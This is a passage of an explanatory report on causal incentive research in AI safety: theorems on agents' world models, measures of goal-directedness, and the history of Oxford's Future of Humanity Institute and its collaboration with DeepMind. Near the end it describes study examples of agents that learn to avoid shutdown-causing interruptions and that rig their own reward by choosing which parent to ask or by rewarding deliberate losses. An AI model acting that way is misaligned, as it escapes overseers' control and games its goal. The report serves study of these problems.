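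With r = 6, the chance of more than six openings is 65 percent, so the robot should pursue that result. With r = 7, the chance of more than seven is only 38 percent, so the robot should switch. From a switch at seven, the observer can infer that the door opens between about 64 and 74 percent of the time. With 100 pushes, the range would be only about one percentage point wide. By repeating this for every state, action and outcome, the observer can build a complete model of the environment without access to the agent's internals.

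Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee applied to none of them. Even so, the average error in the recovered model was low, and it fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. This is encouraging for practical use, though an environment with 20 states is very small.

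The result doesn't apply to agents that care only about the next step. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work but not how likely that action is to work, and Richens and colleagues prove that an optimal agent of this kind can reveal nothing about the probabilities.

Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no "model-free" route to general agents, one that avoids learning how the world works. This conclusion depends on what counts as containing a model. The theorem shows that an observer can calculate the environment's probabilities from the agent's policy. An enormous table listing the right action for every goal and history would also meet this standard, although it would never predict anything. The researchers accept that they have not shown that an agent uses its model to plan, or what the agent knows in any deeper sense.

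Their claim is still more substantial than the "good regulator theorem" of 1970, which people often cite as proof that a good controller must model what it controls. That theorem shows only that, under strong assumptions, the controller behaves deterministically, as would a controller that always did the same thing.

The two world-model theorems also differ in how much the agent has to know. Adapting to a changed environment requires more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. Suppose two features of the environment always change at the same moment, and one causes the other. An agent can pursue any goal if it knows how likely each combination is after each action, even if it doesn't know which feature is the cause. But if somebody then sets one feature directly, the agent needs to know whether the other will change too.

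Other researchers soon took up the subject. *General agents contain world models* assumed full observation, an assumption that *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) claims in its title to drop. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) cites both theorems and presents "selection theorems", which describe what any agent that performs well under uncertainty must be like.

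### Why prediction still fails

Alexis Bellot, Richens and Everitt show in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) that, although behaviour reveals much about an agent, it is often not enough to predict what the agent will do in a new environment. All three had also worked on the general-agents paper, which came out the same month, so this is a second result from the same group rather than a rebuttal.

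They assume that an AI system chooses whatever its world model predicts will maximise its utility, and that the system is "grounded" in one environment, meaning that its model correctly predicts the effects of each decision there. The observer has complete data from that environment. The system is "weakly predictable" in a new environment if the observer can rule out at least one decision, and "strongly predictable" if the observer can rule out all but one.

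Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, here called A and B. These are the results in training:

| Patient's blood pressure | Share of patients | Recover with A | Recover with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 40% | 50% | 100% |
| Poor | 60% | 33% | 33% |

Now suppose all patients also take a second drug that makes their blood pressure good. B worked for everyone with good blood pressure, but the people whose pressure was good without the second drug may differ from the rest in other ways, such as fitness, so B may not be the better choice here. Bellot and colleagues construct two world models that both fit the training data exactly. In one, A would cure 20 percent of these patients and B would cure 80 percent. In the other, A would cure 80 percent and B 40 percent. Nobody can tell from the AI's past behaviour which model it has, so nobody can predict which treatment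 it would choose.

The patients who already had good blood pressure add 0.2 to B's advantage in the average recovery rate (0.4 with B minus 0.2 with A). The other 60 percent could add anything from −0.6 to 0.6, because nobody has seen how they respond once their blood pressure is good. The AI must therefore estimate B's advantage at somewhere between −0.4 and 0.8. If 90 percent of the training patients had had good blood pressure, with the same recovery rates, the range would have been 0.35 to 0.55, and an observer could have been sure that the AI would choose B. How predictable a system is depends largely on how common the new conditions were in training.

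Some of the other results are more pessimistic:

- If the observer knows that certain variables will work differently but not how, past behaviour cannot rule out any decision.
- Behaviour never shows whether an AI considers its decisions counterfactually fair, since the data always fit a model in which changing a person's group would make no difference to the expected outcome. They also fit models in which it would matter.
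- If the AI has learned a goal that differs from the one the observer measures, and nothing is known about how the two are related, the observer can infer nothing about its choices in a new environment.

The last problem eases if the two goals are closely related. In the medical example, if the AI's own measure agrees at least 90 percent of the time when a patient recovers by the official measure, the lower limit on B's advantage falls from −0.4 to −0.64. That is still better than the −1 that would hold with no information.

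These limits are compatible with the world-model theorems because the theorems assume the observer has different evidence. To apply the 2024 theorem to the medical AI, an observer would need to know what the AI chooses when patients take the second drug and when random fractions of them do. But the observer in the medical example is trying to predict those choices. Bellot and colleagues prove that their bounds tighten as a system becomes grounded in more environments, and they cite the 2024 theorem to support their assumption that capable systems have world models. The 2025 theorem concerns new goals in the same environment, so it doesn't show what an agent would do if the environment changed.

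The theorems also rely on the agent's competence to connect its model with the true one. An agent must have the relevant facts right to do well everywhere, but it can do well in one hospital while holding false beliefs about all the others. Richens and colleagues have a version of their theorem that allows for false beliefs. If an agent acts almost optimally by its own model, an observer can use the same either-or goals to recover that model instead of the true one. But the observer must still be able to give the agent those goals, and must assume that it is really pursuing them.

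In safety testing, the theorems are therefore least helpful where people would most like to use them. A developer who has seen a system only in the laboratory may not be able to predict how it will behave elsewhere. Developers hardly need such a prediction if they have already seen the system behave well under every relevant change.

### How well does a goal explain behaviour?

All these results assume that the system is pursuing some goal. *Discovering Agents* gave a yes-or-no test for that, but a measure of degree would be more useful for tracking how systems change. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), who were at Imperial College London, Oxford and Google DeepMind, proposed one in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. They followed Dennett's idea that it is reasonable to attribute a goal to a system if doing so helps to predict its behaviour.

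Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), takes four steps:

1. Choose the variables that might be the system's decisions, and a utility function that it might be pursuing.
2. For each level of utility that the system could attain, find the most random policy that attains it. These policies represent agents of every level of competence that pursue the goal and have no other habits.
3. Pick the one that best predicts the system's actual decisions, scored by the average logarithm of the probability it gave to each decision.
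4. Subtract the score of pure guessing.

Suppose a mouse sees whether cheese is on its left or its right, and goes towards it 80 percent of the time. The best prediction is that it will go towards the cheese with probability 0.8, which scores −0.50. Guessing scores −0.69, so the mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would have a goal-directedness of 0.69, the highest possible for one choice between two options. So would a mouse that always avoided it, because the measure reflects only whether the goal explains the behaviour.

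The measure has some sensible properties. Doubling all the utilities doesn't change the score, random behaviour scores zero, and nothing can be goal-directed towards something it cannot affect. If the goal is unknown, one can score the behaviour against each utility function in a class and take the highest score.

MacDermott and colleagues also proved that if a set of intermediate variables carries all the information between an agent's decisions and its target, the agent is at least as goal-directed towards those variables as towards the target. A tester could then find evidence of a distant goal by looking at nearer ones. Without that condition, an agent may have an instrumental control incentive on a variable and still not appear to be pursuing it, because the value that best serves its goal depends on the circumstances.

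The researchers tested the measure in a small grid where an agent must reach a goal without being blown off a cliff. Scores fell as they made the agent's moves more random. Scores also fell as the goal area grew, even for optimal agents, since success at an easy task is weaker evidence of trying. When the researchers let the algorithm search for the best-fitting goal, the scores stayed high, because the agents always headed for the nearest part of the area and so seemed to want that part in particular.

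The measure's greatest weakness is that it depends on the choice of variables. A mouse that always goes right, wherever the cheese is, scores 0 with respect to the cheese but 0.69 with respect to its own position. Similarly, a recommender that showed everybody extreme posts would get the highest possible score for having the goal of making users extreme, whether it had learned that extreme users click more or was simply broken. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that any deterministic system can seem perfectly goal-directed towards its own actions, so scoring a language model on the text it writes would tell us little. They suggest that changing a system's circumstances, as in *Discovering Agents*, might separate true goals from accidental ones.

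### Tests of language models

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) took a more practical approach. A model may fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't fully use the ability it has, and the paper counts only the second as a lack of goal-directedness. For example, a model that can look up the price of a flight and compare two prices without error should be able to find the cheapest of 20 flights every time. If it checks only five at random and recommends the cheapest of those, it will be right a quarter of the time, because it hasn't fully used its abilities.

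The researchers tested leading models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI on four main tasks that required combining several abilities, and found that most were not fully goal-directed. They also published their testing framework. The models date from spring 2025 or earlier, and developers have since trained their successors much more heavily to complete long tasks, so the finding may not hold for current systems. The approach also depends on estimating abilities correctly, because a model that can do each part of a task separately may lack the ability to combine them.

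*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. It reports conceptual and technical problems in MacDermott's definition. It also argues that looking for goals inside a network does not solve the problem, because it means searching for objectives that nobody has specified. It recommends studying how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations of many interacting systems, instead of relying on explanations borrowed from human psychology.

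The mouse that always goes right supports part of this criticism, since its score depends on what the observer chose to measure. But that does not make the score arbitrary. A train's speed depends on whether it is measured from the platform or from another train, yet anyone who makes the same choice gets the same answer. MacDermott and colleagues claim only this when they describe their score as the evidence that a particular set of variables provides. The criticism does count against any single figure for how goal-directed a model is, particularly if a regulator or developer wanted to use that figure to set a limit.

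*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combined the two approaches that the critics reject. The researchers tested what an agent could do, then altered its environment and gave it tasks with several goals. The agent coped with intermediate goals and with alterations that left the task equally difficult, but harder tasks and irrelevant cues that looked like goals affected its behaviour. The researchers also trained probes, simple classifiers applied to a network's internal activity, to check whether information about the goal was present before and after the agent reasoned. Agreement between behaviour and internal activity would be better evidence of a goal than either alone. The sensitivity to irrelevant cues suggests that this agent's goals were not very stable.

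### Back to incentives

None of this newer work directly answers the original question of what an agent would gain by observing or influencing something, but some of it helps provide the information needed to answer it. Christiano had objected that a yes-or-no answer gives too little information. In the recommender example, the missing number was how often extreme posts convert moderate users. An analyst can recover this kind of probability using the either-or goals of the 2025 theorem, and could then calculate the size of the recommender's control incentive if they also knew its utility.

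But an ordinary recommender doesn't meet the theorem's conditions. It pursues clicks and can't be instructed to pursue other goals, and it can't observe its users' opinions. In the earlier example, extreme users also never become moderate again, so some states can't be reached from others. A general-purpose assistant that follows instructions comes closer to meeting the conditions, but its environment includes people whose beliefs it can't fully observe.

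The analyst would also need to know the agent's utility, and the newer work helps less with this. The world-model theorems assume that the observer knows the agent's goal, and the measures of goal-directedness show only how well a proposed goal fits the behaviour seen so far. These measures may not distinguish a system whose goal is reward from one whose goal is to do its task well. The limits that Bellot and colleagues proved also apply, because an agent's first opportunity to tamper puts it in a new environment.

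## What happened to the people and the research when the institute closed?

Oxford's philosophy faculty, which housed the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), froze the institute's hiring and fundraising in 2020. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024. FHI gives this chronology in the statement that replaced its website. The journalist Tom Ough, in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* (2024), dates the hiring freeze to late 2020 and adds that FHI could occasionally negotiate an exception.

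The institute had been shrinking for years by the time it closed. It had about 40 staff just before the pandemic, Sandberg writes, but its largest team, which worked on AI governance, left the university in 2021 to escape the faculty's restrictions. By June 2022, according to Ough, the headcount had fallen back to its 2017 level. A large part of the £13.3 million that Open Philanthropy granted FHI in 2018 went unspent, because the faculty had little capacity to handle new appointments and then froze them.

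In its statement, FHI blames "administrative headwinds" within the faculty. The university told Ough only that it had decided to close FHI after one of its regular reviews of how it organises research, and that researchers elsewhere in Oxford would probably continue the work. Bostrom says the university told him it was closing the institute because it lacked the capacity to manage it.

Some of FHI's people held the institute partly responsible. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had led its programme for young researchers, resigned in August 2021 with a letter saying that Bostrom had put his own research ahead of relations with the university. In January 2023 Bostrom published and apologised for an email from 1996 in which he had called Black people less intelligent than white people. The university suspended him while it investigated. In August it told him that it did not consider him racist, and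 he returned to work. Bostrom told Ough that the university had said the email played no part in the closure. None of these explanations involves causal incentive research, so the group's successes or failures are unlikely to have contributed to the closure.

The table sets the institute's last years beside those of the Causal Incentives Working Group.

| Date | FHI | Working group |
|---|---|---|
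| Late 2020 | Hiring freeze begins | Carey and Everitt found the group, by FHI's account |
| 2021 | Governance team leaves the university | Members publish five papers |
| July 2022 | Headcount is down to its 2017 level | Carey leaves FHI for a DeepMind internship |
| July 2023 | Bostrom is still under suspension | Three members give a tutorial, and the group has 13 members |
| Late 2023 | Faculty decides not to renew contracts | Ward and others publish their definition of deception |
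| April 2024 | Institute closes | Hammond has just lost his desk there |

The hiring freeze began at about the same time as the group, so FHI could never freely hire anyone to work on the group's research.

### The members in July 2023

On 31 July 2023 Carey, Fox and Everitt gave their tutorial at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence. In their slides, Carey and colleagues listed these members:

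- Oxford: Ryan Carey, James Fox, Lewis Hammond, David Hyland and Shreshth Malik;
- Google DeepMind: Tom Everitt and Jon Richens;
- Imperial College London: Matt MacDermott and Francis Rhys Ward;
- other universities: Reuben Adams (University College London), Sebastian Benthall (New York University), Damiano Fornasiere (Barcelona) and Milad Kazemi (King's College London).

Membership was loosely related to authorship. Six of the 13 members have no paper on the group's list of publications, while Ramana Kumar of DeepMind, who co-wrote three, is not a member. The group seems to have been a regular meeting of interested people, some of whom wrote papers together.

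The group still had at least one member at FHI when the institute closed, although nobody is listed under FHI. Ough reports that Hammond joined FHI in 2019 and was still working at a desk there in March 2024, when a university IT worker told him that the institute was closing and that he would have to return his computer. Hammond was also a doctoral student in Oxford's computer science department, so listing him under "Oxford" was accurate but hid his tie to FHI. Ough doesn't say what post he held at FHI, but he may have held one of the scholarships it began offering to Oxford doctoral students in 2018.

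In the tutorial, Everitt covered causality and generalisation, Carey covered fairness, manipulation and human control, and Fox covered the identification of agents and games between them. Many of the slides, including some in Carey's and Fox's parts, still carried a label restricting them to DeepMind's full-time employees. The speakers had probably reused material from talks inside the company, which suggests that the Oxford students were working closely with DeepMind.

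Everitt's part included his theorem with Richens on causal world models, which the slides describe as forthcoming. So more than eight months before FHI closed, the research was already moving from predicting behaviour to inferring what an agent knows, and the closure can't have prompted that change.

### Who wrote the papers

The affiliations listed on the papers are a poor guide to FHI's share of the research. Carey's early papers on incentives, including one he wrote with colleagues in 2020, list him under the University of Oxford even though FHI employed him at the time. The 2023 paper on causality in games also lists Hammond under Oxford. FHI did little to claim the research. Its closing statement lists eight key papers on AI safety, none of them from the group.

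DeepMind's part in the research is easier to see, since Everitt, Kumar and colleagues list it as their only affiliation in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019).

The next table therefore counts authors by where they are known to have been at the time, whatever they put on the title page. It treats Carey as an FHI author until July 2022 and Hammond as one until the closure. The first 20 papers are those on the Causal Incentives Working Group's own list. That list stops in 2024, and in March 2026 the same paper was still at the top. The other six are later papers that continue the research and have at least one of the 13 members as an author:

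- the two papers on measuring goal-directedness, from 2024 and 2025;
- the 2025 papers by Richens and colleagues on world models and Bellot and colleagues on the limits of prediction;
- the 2026 papers by Benthall and Lujan on economic models and Friedl and colleagues on eliciting latent knowledge.

| Year | Papers | With Everitt (DeepMind) | With an Oxford author | With an author at FHI | With Ward or MacDermott, while at Imperial |
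|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2020 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2021 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 2022 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 2023 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 2024, on the group's list | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2024, after the closure | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2025 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2026, to June | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Everitt is an author of 23 of the 26 papers. Nine of the 18 papers published up to the end of 2023 had a co-author at FHI, far more than the title pages suggest. Neither of the 2024 papers on the group's list had one, though the institute was still open when they were written.

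Oxford authors from outside FHI also became rare at almost the same time. Ten of the 18 papers up to 2023 have an Oxford author, but only one of the eight since then does. *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, which Fox co-wrote with MacDermott, Francesco Belardinelli and Everitt, is that one paper and the last of the 26 with authors from both Oxford and DeepMind. The research therefore continued after FHI closed, but with little joint authorship between the two institutions.

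Imperial had taken over much of Oxford's role as the outside partner before the institute closed, so the shift was not a response to the closure. Ward or MacDermott co-wrote four of the six papers from 2023, including one with Oxford authors and none from DeepMind.

The pace of publication is harder to interpret. The group's list has 11 papers from the 41 months before Carey left FHI (3.2 a year) and nine from the 21 months between his departure and the closure (5.1 a year). Members wrote at least six in the 26 months after the closure (at least 2.8 a year).

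The most productive period began after Carey left, but publication lags behind research, and some of the work published in 2023 must have started while he was still at FHI. The apparent fall after the closure is also uncertain. If the true rate hadn't changed, chance alone would produce a drop at least this large about one time in six. The fall also depends on the cutoff, because both 2024 papers on the group's list went to conferences held a few weeks after FHI closed. Counting them as later work would change the totals from nine before the closure and six after it to seven and eight.

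Deciding what to count matters just as much. *Richens, Jonathan*, ML Anthology's index of his publications, lists *Discovering Agents* under 2024, but that entry is a reprinted abstract of a paper that first came out in 2022. The index also lists a 2025 paper on plasticity and empowerment that Richens wrote with 15 others. The table omits this paper because its subject is further from causal incentives, though a broader count would include it. The numbers show that the research didn't stop when Carey left or when the institute closed, but they are too small to show whether it slowed down.

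### Where the authors went

Carey's internship at DeepMind ended in October 2022, and he went back to his doctorate in statistics. In his third year, he still described himself on his department's website as a collaborator of the group. He also worked as a teaching assistant in 2022 and 2023, according to his curriculum vitae. His last two papers on the group's list date from 2023, and he completed his thesis on incentives and AI safety in 2024. He is not an author of any of the six later papers.

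Fox also finished his doctorate around the time FHI closed, depositing his Oxford thesis six months later, on 15 October (Fox, 2024). A training centre backed by the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a British public funder, had paid for his doctorate, and his supervisors were in the computer science department, so the closure would not have taken away his funding or supervision.

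Carey and Fox, two of the main Oxford authors, reached the end of their doctorates in the year the institute closed, so it is hard to say why Oxford's name disappeared from the papers. They might have stopped writing these papers anyway, since students who finish a doctorate often move to other subjects or employers. But if FHI had been able to hire, it could have offered them jobs in Oxford.

Hammond is the only member of the group known to have been directly affected by the closure. He described the last years to Ough as a slow death, and said he wasn't surprised to hear the news from the IT worker. He and his colleagues left the building they had shared with the Centre for Effective Altruism and other non-profits, and university staff barred the remaining tenants from using the empty room. Hammond had been first author of two of the group's papers on games and a co-author of a third, but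 not an author of any of the six later ones.

MacDermott and Ward were at Imperial, so the closure did not affect their positions. Both kept working with Everitt. MacDermott was the first author of *Measuring Goal-Directedness* in 2024. Ward co-wrote the 2026 paper with Friedl and colleagues, and by then he listed himself as an independent researcher.

Chris van Merwijk and Carolyn Ashurst each have one paper on the group's list, both from early 2022. Neither was among the group's 13 members in July 2023, so they had apparently left this line of research well before FHI closed.

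Sebastian Farquhar was the first-named author of a 2017 report on existential risk for the Global Priorities Project, which FHI ran with the Centre for Effective Altruism. He had joined DeepMind by 2022, and by 2024 he was one of three people reporting on the work of Google DeepMind's main safety team.

Allan Dafoe, who had run FHI's governance programme and commented on the first DeepMind paper about incentives, made a similar move. By 2024 he was one of that team's four leaders, and Shane Legg, who had co-written that paper, was its executive sponsor.

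### Causal research inside Google DeepMind

While FHI was closing, its old partner was expanding. Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024), in *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, report that their team grew by 39 percent in 2023 and by another 37 percent in the first part of 2024, which means it nearly doubled. (Their report is headed October 2024, though its successor dates it to August.)

Shah and colleagues describe research on causal incentives as a long-running stream within the team, and say that much of it involves outside collaborators from the working group. Their three examples are papers on intention, deception and decision theory. Each has an Imperial student as first author, and none has an Oxford author. The collaboration that DeepMind chose to describe within six months after FHI closed was therefore mostly with Imperial.

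Shah and colleagues describe the team's three "big bets" as helping people supervise capable systems, testing whether models are dangerous, and interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. Causal research was not among them, but they expected it to help with methods that manage an agent's incentives, such as rewarding the steps of its work instead of the outcome. They also thought it could help check whether an agent behaves consistently over long periods.

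In the next report, *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) write that the team now focuses more on getting safety measures into Google's products. One new group works directly with the developers of Gemini, Google's main family of models. The team had previously preferred more conceptual approaches that might scale to superintelligence, and had avoided Gemini's immediate problems because they took a lot of effort and seemed unlike future risks. It changed its mind partly because models like today's might soon do AI research.

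The 2026 report still has a "Causal Alignment" heading, with one paragraph beneath it. The stated aim is now to understand agency more deeply, especially how much experiments can reveal about an agent's beliefs, goals and intentions. Shah and Farquhar mention the theorem on general agents and the attempts to measure goal-directedness in language models. They hope these will grow into a general theory of "behavioural interpretability" and practical tools for AI agents. They don't mention incentives in that paragraph, or the working group anywhere in the report.

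Incentives come up elsewhere in the report, in connection with the training method MONA, which Shah and Farquhar classify as work on supervising capable systems. DeepMind is still interested in removing bad incentives, but it no longer treats this as a task specific to its causal researchers.

The team kept the heading during a period when it was cutting back other work. In 2024 it had invested heavily in sparse autoencoders, a technique for breaking a network's internal activity into interpretable parts. Most attempts to use them in practice failed, and the interpretability researchers moved most of their effort elsewhere. Causal research has produced few tools that developers use, so its place in a more practical team suggests that the team's leaders still value it. But the heading is weak evidence of the resources causal research gets. Both reports are the team's own accounts of its work,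 and the later one ends by inviting job applications. Neither gives the number of people who work on causal research.

The working group's relationship to DeepMind has also become less clear. Everitt still described himself as its leader on his Bluesky profile in November 2025. Shallow Review's *Google Deepmind*, an entry in an outside directory of AI safety research, listed the group among the company's safety teams in April 2026. Less than three years earlier, 11 of the group's 13 members had worked or studied elsewhere. The directory may have listed it there only because Everitt works at DeepMind, or the group may have become a DeepMind team in practice as its student members finished their degrees.

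Several people who wrote the early papers were certainly still at DeepMind. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, the 2025 plan setting out DeepMind's overall strategy, lists 30 authors, including Everitt, Farquhar, Legg, Victoria Krakovna and Zachary Kenton, all five of whom have papers on the group's list. But some of the research still draws on people outside DeepMind. The June 2026 paper on latent knowledge has five authors. Three are from outside the company, and none of the five lists an affiliation with Oxford.

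## Did joint authorship protect the research?

Joint authorship probably did less to keep causal incentive analysis going than Tom Everitt's job at DeepMind did. This is an inference from author lists, dates, funding acknowledgements and the fate of two other papers that FHI and DeepMind researchers wrote together. No participant seems to have explained publicly why the research lasted. Shah and colleagues come closest in their 2024 report, writing that outside collaborators take part in much of DeepMind's causal research, but they don't claim that the research depended on them.

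### What sharing papers could do

People who write a paper together usually understand it well enough to extend it, so the knowledge should survive if one institution drops out. The concepts that Carey and colleagues introduced in 2020 did survive this way. Everitt and Legg were among the co-authors, and DeepMind researchers still used the path test for instrumental control incentives in their 2025 proof about MONA.

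But joint authorship could protect only what Oxford had added. Everitt and colleagues wrote the first paper entirely at DeepMind, so the company would have kept the basic method anyway. Joint authorship also didn't preserve all of Oxford's additions. Hammond and Fox developed the theory of games between agents in three of the group's papers, two of which Everitt co-wrote, but none of the six later papers that continue the group's research is mainly about games.

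Shared credit might also help by giving two institutions a reason to defend the same research. If it did here, I would expect both to have claimed the research as a success. DeepMind did, but FHI left it out of the list of key papers in its closing statement.

Finally, a student or fellow who has written papers with people at a second institution may find a job there. Carey and Everitt had written six papers together by the time Carey went from FHI to his DeepMind internship. This presumably helped him, but the internship was short. Jan Leike's move from FHI to DeepMind in 2016 was more lasting. He wrote a paper with DeepMind's Laurent Orseau before he moved and another with FHI's Stuart Armstrong afterwards, so joint papers may result from such moves as well as cause them.

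### Two joint papers that started no programme

If joint authorship were enough to sustain a line of research, other papers by FHI and DeepMind researchers should also have led to continuing programmes. In one such paper, *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong asked how people can interrupt a learning agent without teaching it to avoid interruptions. In their example, a warehouse robot can sort boxes indoors or fetch boxes from outside. Fetching is more important and earns a bigger reward, but half the time it rains, and a person has to shut the robot down and carry it in. The robot learns to stay indoors, although nobody meant to change its task.

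Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary replacement of the agent's policy. An agent is safely interruptible, roughly, if its own choices still converge on those that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. Q-learning has this property, but Sarsa doesn't, because it learns the value of the policy it follows, interruptions included. In one small example, the best behaviour is worth 2 points without interruptions, with later rewards counting for less. Once interruptions succeed at least half the time, that behaviour is worth less than 1.75, and Sarsa instead learns one worth 1.8 that never leads to an interruption. The remedy is to update Sarsa using the action its own policy would have chosen next, instead of the one the interruption forced.

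In its 2016 review, the Future of Humanity Institute counted more than a hundred media articles about the paper and noted that the DeepMind co-founders Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg had pinned tweets about it. Orseau and Armstrong still didn't know whether algorithms that search directly over policies could be made safely interruptible, or how to build an agent that would prepare for a scheduled shutdown without resisting it.

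No standing group or series of joint papers on interruption seems to have followed. Other researchers extended the idea to systems with several agents. Langlois and Everitt, neither of whom was at FHI, returned to the subject in 2021. Their finding that evolution strategies take account of overrides is relevant to the question about policy search.

Armstrong and Orseau wrote together again four years later, on a different problem. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) is about agents that learn what to value while already acting on it. Its example is a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and accepts the answer as final. If the child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor", it can choose its own goal by choosing whom to ask, and it has a reason to ask its mother because a banker's rewards are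 easier to earn.

They call a learning process "riggable" if the agent's policy can change the reward function that it will end up with on average. A process is "uninfluenceable" if the right reward function depends only on facts about the environment, which the agent merely discovers. Formally, if R is a reward function and μ a possible environment,

P(R | history) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | history), summed over all μ.

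Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable one may still be open to manipulation. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent gets a reward if it wins. Before the toss, it can change the rule so that it gets the reward if its opponent wins. A reward for a white win and a reward for a black win remain equally likely, so the process is unriggable. The agent will still make the change, because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

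Like Everitt and Hutter's earlier counterfactual remedy for reward tampering, Armstrong and colleagues' remedy has the agent learn what it would have been told if it had followed a fixed default policy. They tested it on a grid of 12 squares, where taking the money is worth 10 to a banker and taking the stethoscope is worth 1 to a doctor. Each step subtracts 0.1 from the reward. The default policy is to walk straight to the mother, so her answer counts as the correct one. In the first two rows of the table, the agent knows beforehand what each parent would say.

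| What the parents would say | What the ordinary agent does | Reward it expects | Reward by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Checks with the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each equally likely to say either | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
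| Both the same, but the agent doesn't know which | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

The second row is the most troubling. The agent knows that either parent would tell it to be a doctor, so it avoids asking. As long as it hasn't asked, it values the money at half a banker's reward.

This paper had broad institutional support. Armstrong was at FHI, and his three co-authors, Leike, Orseau and Legg, were at DeepMind. DeepMind, the Leverhulme Trust, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and an AI safety programme named after Alexander Tamas funded the work. Armstrong and colleagues suggested testing the problem on standard benchmarks and looking for learning processes that are "almost unriggable" but easier to modify. Again, no continuing joint programme seems to have followed.

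Causal incentive researchers took up both ideas. *Agent Incentives* lists the work on learning rewards and on interruptibility among the applications of causal influence diagrams, and Farquhar and colleagues treat learning rewards online as one of the problems that path-specific objectives cover. The results outlasted the original collaboration because other researchers had a use for them.

Shared authorship was not enough to create a programme, and neither was a DeepMind salary, which Orseau, Leike and Legg all had. The causal work also had a method that could be applied to many problems in turn, a researcher who had made it his main subject, and students who needed thesis topics. Two cases can't show which of these mattered most. Both joint efforts also seem to have ended while FHI was still open, so they help explain what keeps research going, but not how it survives the loss of an institute.

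Corporate funding didn't keep FHI's project with the reinsurance company Amlin at the institute either. Sandberg believes the partnership was the Oxford philosophy department's first collaboration with industry. Amlin paid FHI £0.9 million between 2013 and 2016, and the project produced a scoring system for systemic risk in insurance. FHI then handed the research to another collaboration in Oxford because it didn't fit naturally with the institute's interests.

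### One researcher at DeepMind

Everitt co-wrote 23 of the 26 papers published up to June 2026, and the research continued after Carey, Fox and Hammond stopped appearing as co-authors. Both would be expected if Everitt's salaried post kept the research alive.

Everitt's post at DeepMind overlaps with joint authorship as an explanation, because he was the DeepMind co-author of nearly every joint paper. If the research had depended on authors in both places, it should have faltered when the Oxford authors stopped contributing. But the three papers from 2025, after FHI closed, have no Oxford author, and neither does the 2024 theorem on causal world models, by Richens and Everitt. This favours Everitt's post as the explanation.

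Everitt's post doesn't fully explain why the research survived. He was first or joint first author of only four of the 20 papers on the Causal Incentives Working Group's list, and those four all date from 2021 or earlier. Students and other colleagues led the rest, and without them there would have been far less research to continue. They could also do research without him. In 2023 Fox, MacDermott, Hammond and three senior colleagues won a best paper award for a study of games whose players forget what they knew earlier, and Everitt was not an author.

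Another example is *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems* (2024), which appeared three months after FHI closed. It addresses the same unsolved case as Carey's thesis, in which an agent's decisions can't be worked out one at a time. Its acknowledgements list Everitt as one of two people who commented on drafts. Researchers can evidently still get his help without making him a co-author, so counting joint papers understates their contact with him.

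### Who paid the students

If doctoral funding from outside FHI sustained the research during the institute's decline, the acknowledgements should name other funders, and the students should have kept publishing until their degrees ended and then stopped. Both predictions hold reasonably well for the Oxford students.

Hammond and colleagues report in their 2023 paper on causality in games that the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, which backed Fox's training centre, also gave Hammond a studentship. Michael Wooldridge, one of the professors, had a fellowship from UK Research and Innovation, the national funding body. The paper doesn't name FHI. Two years earlier, *Agent Incentives* named only the Leverhulme and Canadian grants that also supported the 2020 paper.

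FHI paid for more than the acknowledgements show. They don't mention Carey's salary, though FHI employed him when he co-wrote *Agent Incentives*. FHI may also have added to Hammond's studentship, or it may have given him only a desk. Either way, the hiring freeze could not cut off his main grant, which came from a research council.

The source of the students' money therefore helps explain why Oxford authors kept publishing up to 2023, when FHI could barely hire. It can't explain the papers since 2024, because studentships last only a few years and Carey and Fox were by then finishing their doctorates.

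### Whether cheap research survives more easily

Low cost made it easier for the causal research to continue but didn't ensure that it would. Proofs about diagrams cost little apart from people's time, and the early experiments were hardly more expensive. But the two joint papers on interruption and reward learning were just as cheap, and those projects didn't last. The first paper contains only proofs, and the second used an agent with 36 possible states, which an ordinary computer can train quickly.

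FHI had money in its last years, when much of its largest grant went unspent. Sandberg describes a small grant that took 308 emails to get into FHI's account, even though both the funder and the university had approved it. Even cheap research needs people with the time to do it, and FHI needed permission to employ them.

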